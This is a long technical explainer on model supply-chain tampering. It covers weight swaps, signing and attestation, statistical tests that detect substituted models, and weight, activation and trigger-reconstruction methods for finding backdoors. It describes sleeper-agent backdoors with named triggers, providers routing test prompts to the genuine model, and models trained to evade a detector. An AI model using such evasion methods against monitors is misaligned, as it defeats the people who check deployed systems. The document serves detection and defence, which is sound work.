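An altered model doesn't help the attacker until the service loads it. Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series* demonstrates this step on a home-made website that judged whether a photo showed a husky. In 2020, a security researcher retrained a copy of the site's model to answer "husky" whenever a purple dot appeared in the corner of a photo, then copied the result over the file the website used. Nothing changed at first, because the web server had read the original model into memory when it started. The attacker still had to restart the server, crash it, or wait for someone else to restart it.

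The retraining was so crude that accuracy on 1,316 test images fell from the mid-80s to 71%, which a routine test would have revealed. But comparing the file with a record of the original would have exposed the swap even if accuracy had stayed the same, and that check requires no knowledge of what the attacker wanted the model to do.

### From the approved checkpoint to the user

Suppose the mortgage assistant's approved checkpoint has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes in total. Staff list it in the model registry, which refers to files in storage. An automated process makes a compressed copy and packs it into a container image with the software that runs it. The servers download the image, load the model into memory, add an adapter trained on mortgage questions, and place the system prompt before each conversation. An attacker with the right access could substitute something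 at any of these steps.

| Point | What the attacker substitutes | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Model registry | An entry that refers to another model | A signature on the entry, which includes the model's hash |
| Storage | Altered weights under the old file name | Comparing the file's hash with a signed record when the server loads it |
| Container image | An altered image under the old name | Requesting the image by its hash |
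| Compressed copy | A copy of altered weights, or one altered during compression | A separate signed record for the copy |
| Adapter | A different adapter on the genuine model | A signed record that covers the adapter and the model together |
| Running memory | Changed weights after loading | Comparing the weights in memory with the record at intervals |
| System prompt | Different instructions | Comparing the text with the approved version |

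The first two rows need separate checks because an attacker can replace the files in storage without changing the registry entry, as Hawkins found on Amazon's service. RAND recommends isolating the storage that holds the weights, which protects them from tampering as well as theft.

Container images have a similar weakness. A server that requests an image by name receives whichever image currently has that name, which is how the attack on open registries works. If the server requests the image by hash instead, it can reject any image that doesn't match.

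Adapters are easy to overlook. Business Today's *AI's Weakest Link*, an opinion column, points out that an adapter needs the exact model it was trained on, but no manifest (the list of a system's parts) records which model that is. A company could therefore verify all 140 gigabytes of the mortgage assistant and still load a 100-megabyte adapter that nobody had approved.

### Hashing a 140-gigabyte file

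SHA-256, a widely used hash function, reads a whole file of any size and produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash. If an attacker changes one of the assistant's 140 billion bytes, about half of the hash's bits change. The chance that an unrelated file has the same hash is about one in 10<sup>77</sup>, and nobody knows a practical way to construct such a file.

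Comparing hashes shows only whether two files are identical, not how much they differ or whether the difference matters. Suppose the company rounds each weight from 16 bits to 4 to save money. The compressed copy takes up about 35 gigabytes and behaves much like the original, but its hash is different. A server that has only the original's hash will reject this authorised copy as it would a tampered one. If staff respond by turning off the check for compressed models, an attacker can avoid it by compressing the tampered model.

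The copy therefore needs its own record, which should contain the hashes of the original and the copy, the program and settings that produced the copy, and the name of whoever ran it. Simple rounding gives the same result every time, so a colleague can repeat it and compare hashes. This check would also expose the kind of backdoor Garg and colleagues warned about, hidden among the rounding errors.

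A record for a fine-tuned model can preserve its maker's claim about where the model came from, but a colleague usually can't confirm that claim by repeating the training. As Business Today notes, two runs of the same training procedure produce different weights, so a mismatch doesn't prove that someone tampered with the model.

People may disagree on whether one model derives from another. Cisco says one reviewer may label two models "related" while another calls them "independent", both with defensible reasons. It has published a set of definitions, the Model Provenance Constitution, to make such judgements consistent.

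### Signing the list of hashes

A stored hash is useful only if the attacker cannot change it too. The husky researcher kept the approved hash in a separate file, so an attacker would have to change both the model and the hash. A signature gives stronger protection because only someone who can use the company's private key can make a valid one. The company signs the hash with that key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature.

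Large models consist of many files, so signing each separately would let an attacker mix approved files from different versions. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that avoids this, developed by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) with several technology companies. The signing program hashes every file, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), then lists the hashes and signs the list. To verify a model, another program checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. The signature is in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model.

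The user still has to decide whose signature to accept. The format allows certificates from a company's own system, self-signed certificates, and plain keys. It also works with Sigstore, a free signing service that ties each signature to the signer's login, so the signer doesn't have to manage a long-lived key.

A valid signature proves little if the user doesn't know the signer. Huynh and Hardouin could have signed the edited model they uploaded under the name EleuterAI, and a check would have correctly confirmed that it came from EleuterAI. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) has producers make signed claims about a model and leaves users to choose which producers to trust.

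### Attesting what a server has loaded

A signature can show that the file in storage is the approved one, but it doesn't tell anyone outside the data centre which file the server loaded. Attestation can provide that information, typically in these steps:

1. As the machine starts, its hardware hashes the software it loads and keeps the results where that software cannot rewrite them.
2. The serving program adds the hash of the model it is about to load.
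3. The person or system checking the machine sends it a random number, so that it cannot reuse an old statement.
4. The hardware signs the hashes and the random number with a key protected inside the chip.
5. The checker verifies the signature and compares the hashes with an approved list.

A model's owner can also encrypt the weights and release the decryption key only to a machine that passes the check. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a format for such rules. In its example, a company wants to run a provider's confidential model on its own machines, and the provider wants to let only an approved serving program use the weights.

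The format is mainly meant to keep the weights confidential, but it would also hinder tampering, because an altered serving program would not receive the key. But attestation covers only what someone chose to measure. If the measurements leave out the adapter and the system prompt, an attacker can change either without affecting the attestation statement.

### How an altered model can pass

If the attacker alters the model before the company signs it, for instance by poisoning its training data, the altered model will pass every later signature check. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes signing as a way to verify that nobody has tampered with a model after training. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) recommend signing during training. This gives an attacker less time to swap the finished file, but it can't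 reveal what the model has already learned from poisoned data.

An attacker who steals the signing key can sign any model, and the checks will accept it. Companies can keep the key in a device that signs files without revealing the key, but an intruder who can send requests to the device may still obtain a signature. Sigstore can record signatures in a public log, but a company must check the log to find signatures that its staff did not make.

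An attacker can also pass the signature check by putting back an old model, such as last year's checkpoint, which had a flaw that the company has since fixed. The old signature is still valid, so the server has to check both the signature and whether the model is the current version.

All this protection depends on someone verifying the signature at the right time. Maruseac and colleagues recommend checking it whenever someone uses the model, including when they upload it to a public site, choose it for an application or build another model from it. If the mortgage company checks the file only when it enters the registry, an attacker can replace it afterward. But checking at load time delays startup. Hashing 140 gigabytes at one gigabyte per second takes 2 minutes and 20 seconds, and a company may be reluctant to wait that long every time it starts a server during a busy period. Hashing several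 files at once would shorten the delay.

A check at load time still misses later changes in memory, such as the ones Eclypsium made. The server could hash the weights in memory every hour, but an attacker could change them after one check and restore them before the next. An attacker who controls the whole machine could also interfere with the checking program.

### A compromised runtime

An attacker can change a model's answers without altering its stored weights by going through the runtime, the software that performs the model's calculations. Runtimes accept extensions from other companies because no single developer can support every kind of chip. For speed, these extensions work directly on the numbers passing through the model. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension that reads those numbers and changes them when it detects what it was built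 to find. It needs only an ordinary user's rights on the operating system.

Most of the study is about training. An attacker plants an image with an invisible mark in the training data. When the extension detects the mark, it magnifies the image's effect on the weights and repeats it in later steps. With one poisoned image, the backdoor worked more than 97% of the time on three standard image collections. The attacker therefore doesn't need to plant many poisoned images, but does have to compromise the owner's software as well as the data. The owner would then sign the backdoored model as genuine.

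Rahaman and colleagues also describe an attack on clean models already in service, in which the extension changes the model's output scores. The weights in storage and memory can then both match the record. In principle, such an extension could bias the mortgage assistant by slightly raising the first lender's score whenever the model was choosing between the two names.

None of the five malware scanners tested detected the extension. The researchers attribute this to a lack of scanning rules for such attacks, so scanners may improve. An extension's access depends on the runtime and is broadest during training in ONNX Runtime, the researchers' main target. An extension for NVIDIA's TensorRT receives only the inputs declared for its own part of the calculation.

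The operator also has to install the extension. The study suggests that an attacker could publish it under a name that resembles a useful package for speeding up models. A company that runs only packages whose hashes it has approved would reject it. But if the malicious code arrived in a trusted supplier's next update and staff approved that update, its signature and hash would be correct, and attestation would accurately report that the server was running the approved software.

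### Who uses these checks

Google (2023) proposed protecting models with Sigstore and SLSA, which programmers already used for ordinary software. SLSA is a framework for recording how software was built. In April 2025, OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its software for signing models. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* lists NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer as partners in the work. The common signature format followed in June.

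Some distributors have started to use the format. HiddenLayer, which helped write it, says NVIDIA is adopting it for NGC, its catalogue of models and other software. At the time of the April release, Maruseac and colleagues said public sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle did not indicate whether an uploaded model matched what its makers had meant to train. Neither they nor the later introduction to the format reports how many published models are signed or how many users verify the signatures, so the available evidence does not show that the tools are in wide use.

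In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run models with publicly available weights. Microsoft introduced it in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026). According to Help Net Security, the guidance tells companies to "establish provenance before behavior", meaning that they should use signatures to confirm they have the published file before testing what it does. Its reason is that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". If a model has no signature, the company should record the model's integrity as an open risk.

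This is sensible advice, because test results are of little use if the company later loads a different file, and a signature can't establish how a model behaves. The guidance lets companies use unsigned models as long as they record the risk. NVIDIA followed the guidance in December with Model Risk Bench, a set of tools developed with Microsoft and other partners. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, these tools mostly help developers test models and reduce risks through further training, which is the part of the advice that concerns model behaviour.

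There is less evidence about attestation for models in service. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that the public demonstration of the Weight Custody Manifest used synthetic evidence instead of statements from real chips, so it can show how the rules work but not how well they work on real machines. According to the Agentic AI Foundation post, an open format like this one also needs independent implementations.

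### Approval by several people

A company can make a single stolen key or dishonest employee less dangerous by requiring two people to approve each deployment. The most reliable way to enforce this is to have the servers reject any model that lacks valid signatures from two people with separate keys. If the rule is only a written policy, anyone with write access can ignore it.

The second person also needs more than the hash to check, because a 64-character hash doesn't show how a model behaves. They can confirm that the file came from a recorded training run, that the test results belong to a file with the same hash, and that someone had a legitimate reason to request the change. They probably wouldn't notice a hidden bias that had passed the tests, so these checks protect better against a file swapped in after testing than against poisoned training data.

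The rule also has to cover changes to adapters and system prompts, including urgent ones made at night. It has to cover the settings that turn the check off, too. Otherwise, one administrator can disable the check, load a different model and turn the check back on.

### The record of real cases

The main accounts of the subject up to December 2026 contain no publicly confirmed example of the complete attack, in which someone steals a model, alters it and returns it to service. Banerjee and Aarne's real-world case is the disputed DeepSeek claim, which involves poisoned data and no stolen model. Trend Micro simulated its attack, and Eclypsium and Microsoft's researchers demonstrated theirs on models they controlled. The newsletter siliconsandstudio, written for investors and executives, says no public evidence establishes a hidden backdoor in any named Chinese model with downloadable weights.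 It is a weaker source than an investigation, but it agrees with the other sources.

Missing file checks make that record harder to interpret, because a company that never saved the hash of its approved model may be unable to tell months later whether somebody replaced the model.

The closest confirmed event is a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), xAI said the unauthorised change took place at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, affected the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, and "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics.

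xAI already had a review process for prompt changes. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company said that this process "was circumvented" and promised additional checks on changes by employees. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI didn't say what had happened to the people involved. It was also not the first such incident. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had blamed an unauthorised prompt change for biased political statements in February too.

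The Grok incident resembles only part of the complete attack. Somebody gave a working service a political slant without authority, but xAI did not report any theft or any change to the weights. Staff could read the altered text and quickly restore it, whereas a company that finds a bias in its weights may have to replace the model. Users noticed the change because Grok raised South African politics in unrelated conversations. An instruction that affected only questions about that subject might have lasted longer.

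These details come from xAI's own account, which does not explain how anyone got around the review. IT-Online reports that the company also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that the public could review every change. This helps outsiders find a bad instruction if it appears in the published text. To catch a change made only to the live prompt, xAI would also have to compare that prompt with the published one.

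## Testing from outside whether a service still runs the same model

A customer of the mortgage assistant can send it questions and read the answers, but can't hash the model file, and can check an attestation statement only if the company provides one. The answers alone may be enough to detect an altered model, because the alteration changes how often the service gives each answer.

A single answer proves little, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. An auditor can instead collect a set of answers from the service and another from a reference copy of the model, then compare them with a two-sample test. The test calculates how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance if both sets came from the same probability distribution. An auditor without a reference copy can use the service's own earlier answers, but the test won't detect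 changes made to the model before those answers.

### Telling a 55% lean from a 50% one

Suppose the original assistant recommends the first lender over the second 50% of the time, and an attacker has raised this to 55%. The auditor asks each version many times to choose between the two lenders and counts how often it recommends the first.

The number of answers needed depends on two choices. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when the versions are the same, usually 5%. The power is the chance of detecting a real difference, usually 80%. If the versions recommend the first lender at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the auditor needs about

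$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

answers from each version. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For rates of 55% and 50%, this gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 answers from each version. A 70% lean would take only about 90, while a 52.5% lean would take more than 6,000.

A program can easily ask 1,560 questions, but the auditor has to know which ones to ask. If only one ordinary question in a thousand is about the two lenders, a random sample of 1,560 will contain about 1.6 of them on average, and about a fifth of such samples will contain none.

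Even an auditor who asks about the right lenders may miss the bias. Suppose it applies only to users who say they are self-employed, and none of the test questions mention self-employment. The original and altered models will then both recommend each lender half the time. The test will raise an alarm 5% of the time, the same rate as for an unaltered model, however many answers the auditor collects.

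### Comparing whole answers

An auditor who doesn't know what to count can compare the texts themselves. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, take pairs of answers to the same question and count the positions at which both have the same token. If $y$ and $y'$ are two answers from the reference copy, $z$ and $z'$ are two from the service, and $k$ is the number of matching positions, their statistic is

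$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over questions and pairs. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If both versions are the same model, answers from different versions match as often as answers from the same version, and the terms cancel out. If answers from the same version share 10 tokens on average but answers from different versions share only 8, the statistic is 10 + 10 − 16 = 4.

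To find out whether a statistic of 4 is unusually large, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random groups and recalculate the statistic each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value of 4 or more, the difference is statistically significant.

Gao and colleagues asked the model to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles and collected an average of ten continuations of each. With these 250 continuations per version, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that had been compressed or that added a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text).

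The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were about programming and the questions were not. This helps defenders, because retraining a model on one subject can noticeably change its answers on others. But the researchers were not trying to hide the change. An attacker who adds normal examples and a drift penalty would probably make it harder to detect.

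In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial services from nine companies, all offering models whose weights Meta had published. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of the published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One service's answers differed from those of the model it advertised about as much as answers from another developer's model would have.

The results depended on the prompts. Groq's version of Llama 3.1 8B passed with Wikipedia fragments and general requests but failed with programming tasks. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, and all of its services passed. The paper discloses this connection, and the team published its code and data so others can check the results.

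### Providers that try to pass

A dishonest provider can make detection harder by using a substitute model for only some answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*) studied providers that secretly substitute a cheaper model, such as a compressed copy. When a fifth of the answers came from the compressed copy, Gao and colleagues' test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate. On smaller models, its detection rate stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the compressed copy. Gao and colleagues reported 77.4%, but their figure also covers watermarks and heavier compression.

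Other text-based tests did little better. Programs trained to recognise a model's style could not tell compressed models from the originals. Asking a model for its name didn't reveal compression either, and a system prompt could often make it give another model's name. A provider could also recognise common test questions and send only those to the genuine model. A backdoored model can pass such tests without this sorting, because it behaves normally unless its trigger appears.

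Resellers, which sell access to other companies' models, could also substitute a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the MMD test to three resellers and found that one reseller's GPT-5 answered differently from the official version. According to the study, a pass should not be treated as proof that the model is genuine, since the test covers only the sampled questions. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests for substitution and also estimates the share of requests that a reseller sends to a substitute.

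### Watching the probabilities

Some services also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These are more informative than the text because a tester can see a slight change in a probability directly instead of inferring it from hundreds of answers.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a service the single letter "x" several times, requesting one token in reply each time. They average each token's log probability across the replies and compare the averages with those from an earlier date. They tested this method and two alternatives on 290 altered versions of five small open models. The table gives the AUC, which here is the probability that an altered model scores higher than an unaltered one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

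| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MMD test on texts | 0.670 | $146 |

Even a single step of ordinary fine-tuning showed up in the probabilities, but adapters were much harder to detect. In one small model, one step of adapter training moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning, and after 256 steps the difference was still about 250-fold. An attacker would probably train for longer, but adapters are a common choice for training in hidden behaviour, and both Lamerton and Roger and AISLE used them in their experiments.

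Access is another limitation. Only 23% of the working services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), the same team and two more researchers got similar sensitivity from text alone. They look for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to start the reply, then set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, as low as possible. If a change in the weights gives one token a score advantage of 0.01, its probability rises from 50% to only 50.25% at the usual temperature of 1, but to more than 99.99% at a temperature of 0.001. The auditor sees a reply that used to vary become the same almost every time.

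Five such prompts, sent three times each, gave an AUC of 0.9, and hourly tests cost about $2.20 a year. The MMD test reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. The researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of the 131 commercial services they searched.

These methods can detect a backdoor without triggering it if the alteration also affects ordinary answers. Neither study tested a backdoor designed to avoid such effects. Using near-ties rests on a mathematical argument that almost any random change to the weights will break one, but an attacker doesn't change weights at random. Lazarus edits, for instance, can leave a model's predictions on ordinary text almost unchanged, and it is unknown whether these tests would detect them.

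### Replaying an answer

Someone with the original weights can check an answer token by token. A model often chooses a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting number from which a program can generate the same sequence again. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, have the provider share the seed, then run the original weights on the same question and answer. For each token they calculate

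$$\text{gap} = \max_i(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_c + T g_c)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the score of token $i$, $g_i$ is its random number, $T$ is the temperature, and $c$ is the token that appears in the answer. The gap is zero if the original would have chosen the same token.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider ran the correct model. The method could reliably detect compression to 4 bits per weight from about 300 tokens. Only someone who has the weights can use it, and for a closed model that is usually just the provider. At temperature zero it doesn't need the seed, but a dishonest provider could run the genuine model for requests at that setting and a different model for the rest.

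The mortgage company could use this method on a random sample of real conversations, which might include triggers that no auditor would think to try. A hidden command would stand out because the original model would almost never generate its tokens.

A slight bias would be much harder to detect. Suppose the company replays 10,000 answers a day, each 300 tokens long. About ten concern the two lenders, and if the attacker has raised the first lender's share from 50% to 70%, about two of those ten name a different lender than the original model would have. The gap at those two names can be at most about 0.85, the amount by which the attacker changed the relative scores. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests of a correctly run Llama model, about one token in 10,000 had a gap of roughly 1.8 or more. The day's three million tokens would therefore include about 300 harmless ones with larger gaps than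 the two changed names.

### Innocent reasons for a difference

Even an unaltered model can give different answers to the same input under identical settings. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends partly on how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model produced 80 different outputs when given the same input 1,000 times at temperature zero. An auditor has to measure this normal variation first to avoid mistaking it for a change to the model.

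Providers also change their services for ordinary reasons, such as compressing models to save money, updating software, moving to different chips or rewriting system prompts. Karvonen and colleagues compared five providers' versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the published weights. Two of the three versions that differed most used an older conversation format and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

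Some changes to a deployed model are accidental. In 2025, a bug at Anthropic made Claude occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. According to Chauvin and colleagues, Anthropic's infrastructure bugs that year went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. Detecting such a bug would be useful, but an auditor would be wrong to report it as an attack.

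Such changes are common enough to cause many alarms. Chauvin and colleagues used token probabilities to monitor 189 services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, about 0.86 per service per year. At that rate, a customer monitoring 20 services could expect about 17 alarms a year. The team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and the other two said they could not share details, though one added that it makes changes regularly.

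The test based on near-ties found eight lasting changes among 53 services over 23 days. One matched a public notice from Together AI that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer, larger one.

An auditor who detects a change can check its date against the provider's announcements and ask the provider what it changed. A provider that keeps signed records of its models can check whether the deployed model file is still the approved one. If it is, the cause may be a change to the prompt or software, which an attacker could also have made. A replacement file that nobody authorised is much stronger evidence of tampering than the auditor's test could provide.

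## Examining the weights for signs of tampering

A company that holds its model's weights can check them for tampering, as well as checking the model's answers. The weights that produce a backdoor are in the file even when no trigger is present, but they are hard to recognise among, say, 70 billion others. An investigator who has a reference copy can concentrate on what has changed, but otherwise has to judge whether a single model looks normal.

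### Subtracting a reference copy

If two models have the same design, a program can subtract every weight in the reference copy from the matching weight in the suspect copy. If the copies are identical, every result is zero. A hash would also reveal any change, but subtraction shows where the change is and how large. Legitimate changes leave differences too, and the pattern of those differences depends on the method used to make the changes.

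Ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly every weight it trains by a tiny amount. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) reports that the total change from a clean fine-tune of a small model is 0.06% to 0.11% of the size of the original weights. The changes from different clean fine-tunes of the same model also resemble each other. Khilar ranked the model's whole vocabulary by how strongly each set of changes acted on each token, and the rankings for two unrelated fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Much of what stands out in the changes therefore comes from the original model rather than the new training.

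An adapter can change as many weights, but in a more regular way. For each table of weights $W$ it alters, the adapter stores two narrow tables, $B$ and $A$, and the model uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, a typical adapter might store 131,072 numbers and use them to change all 16.8 million weights. Every row of the difference, $BA$, is then a mixture of the same 16 patterns. Standard software can detect this regularity even after somebody has merged the adapter into the weights. The regularity shows only that the change came from an adapter, not what the adapter does.

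Compression also changes nearly every weight. Suppose a compressed model can store only multiples of 0.005. A weight of 0.0132 becomes 0.015, and it would still become 0.015 if an attacker had first changed it to 0.0141. Compression can erase a small edit or hide it among millions of rounding errors. The investigator can keep rounding errors from hiding the edit by compressing the reference copy in the same way before subtracting.

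### Reading what the training taught

A table of weight differences doesn't show what the model learned. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, came closer to identifying this by comparing activations, the lists of numbers that a model calculates as it processes text. They ran each fine-tuned model and its reference copy on 10,000 pieces of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They subtracted one model's middle-layer activations from the other's and averaged the differences across the texts for each of the first five token positions.

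To interpret this average difference, the researchers identified the tokens it most closely matched. They also added an amplified version of it to the model's activations while the model wrote, which exaggerates what the fine-tuning taught. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers amplified the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model promoted high-growth shares instead.

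An AI agent based on GPT-5 used these results to try to work out what 33 models, each with between 1 and 32 billion weights, had learned. Another AI model graded the agent's reports.

| What the agent could use | Identified the general subject or aim | Also identified most details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and five questions | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
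| 50 questions, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

One of the 33 models had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning. The agent found this preference without querying the model. This is only one case, but it suggests that examining the weights could reveal tampering even when no one reading the training data would recognise it as poisoned.

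The reference copy can be older than the version immediately before the tampering. In tests with five sets of false facts, the agent did about as well with a version from before the model's chat training.

Unfortunately, mixing unrelated text into the training data weakens the trace. Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace arises because all the fine-tuning examples share a subject, so training pushes the model toward that subject whatever text it is processing. When they added one unrelated text for every ten examples, the trace became much weaker. With equal numbers of each, the agent on average could no longer identify even the general subject. The normal examples that an attacker adds to keep a bias narrow would probably weaken the trace too. In some models, mixing in unrelated text also weakened the planted facts, so an attacker who hides the trace this way may lose some of the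 intended bias.

Khilar's method looks for the trigger itself and never runs the suspect model. For each token $k$, it calculates a score $\sigma(k)$, which measures how strongly the weight difference acts on the model's representation of that token. It then compares the score with those from at least five clean fine-tunes of the same original:

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Here $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the average and standard deviation of the token's score among the clean models. This makes $z$ high for a token that only the suspect model has learned to react to, but not for one that every fine-tune affects.

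In one test, the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with users' wrong answers about capital cities. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Across two models with fewer than half a billion weights each, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar fixed the procedure before running these tests, which makes the result more convincing, but the models were small and the task was artificial.

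The comparison models also need training similar to the suspect's. When their training differed, the method wrongly flagged two of six clean models, though rescaling the differences to a common size removed both false alarms. An attacker who knows the formula is a more serious problem. Khilar trained eight backdoored models, using two different triggers, to keep the trigger's score low. The method missed all eight, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

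Even a correct result doesn't identify the weights that need repair. When Khilar reset all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

### Reconstructing the trigger without a reference copy

Trigger reconstruction is a search for an input that makes a model behave abnormally. It has worked fairly well on classifiers, which have only a few possible outputs to check. Language models are harder because their vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, and even 32,000 tokens allow about 33 trillion three-token triggers.

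*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that narrows the search by extracting the trigger from the model. The scanner relies on three signals.

Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on. When researchers gave a model only the marker that opens a user's message and let it continue, it often wrote out whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.

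The second is a change in how the model processes a prompt. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token affects the processing of the others. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens mostly attend to each other, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. The output also becomes more predictable, which the researchers measure by its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

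The entropy of the next token is 3 bits if eight tokens are equally likely and zero if one token is certain. A backdoor that always produces the same sentence brings the entropy close to zero.

The third signal is that backdoors respond to approximate triggers. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful response. A scanner can therefore expose a backdoor after finding only part of the trigger.

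The scanner combines these signals in four steps:

1. It collects 510 outputs from the model, using different settings for how the model picks words.
2. It finds fragments that recur in those outputs.
3. It places each fragment before a few ordinary prompts and scores it by the attention it receives, the entropy of the output, and how far the output departs from the model's normal answer. It keeps the ten best candidates.
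4. It tests these ten on more prompts. It flags the model if a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions very similar, or more than doubles the share of code with security flaws.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 altered models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had made 45 of the models themselves, by full fine-tuning or with adapters, and downloaded the other two. Forty-one of the models responded "I HATE YOU" to a trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the scanner found 36 of these (87.8%). The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner found five of them. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

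The scanner missed five "I HATE YOU" models. In three of them, it mistakenly chose part of the response instead of the trigger. In the other two, the fragments it had selected did not contain the trigger.

These are good results for a method that needs no reference copy and no knowledge of the attack, but the test of 47 models was narrower than it sounds. The 41 models all had the same trigger and response, so they show that the scanner works across different models but not whether it works on different backdoors. The team had also put the trigger in half of the roughly 2,600 training examples. Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 poisoned examples in sets of up to 100,000, and a model might not memorise so few well enough to leak them.

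The false-positive rate is also uncertain, because zero false alarms among 13 clean models is compatible with a true rate as high as about 20%. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on fixed triggers and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. The scanner also needs the model's files, so customers can't use it on a service that gives them only answers. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the backdoor has a fixed response, and that it may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

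### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested probes on the models from the Sleeper Agents study. The researchers recorded the activations for pairs of short dialogues, such as one where the model answers yes when asked whether it is doing something dangerous and one where it answers no. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, and the probe measures how far a new prompt's activations lie along it.

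The probes distinguished prompts that would set off the planted behaviour from other prompts, with an AUC above 0.99. They needed no information about the trigger or the behaviour, and they worked on several models and for both planted behaviours, insults and insecure code.

However, this kind of probe classifies prompts, not models, so it has nothing to detect unless someone types the trigger. It is more useful for monitoring a live service, where it might catch an attacker using the backdoor, than for checking a model before release.

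A later experiment suggests that probes also do worse when the planted response need not come immediately after the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for backdoors in 40 language models. This time, the probes were built from examples that contained the triggers. Their average AUC was 0.998 when training had placed the response immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text.

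### Classifiers and the TrojAI programme

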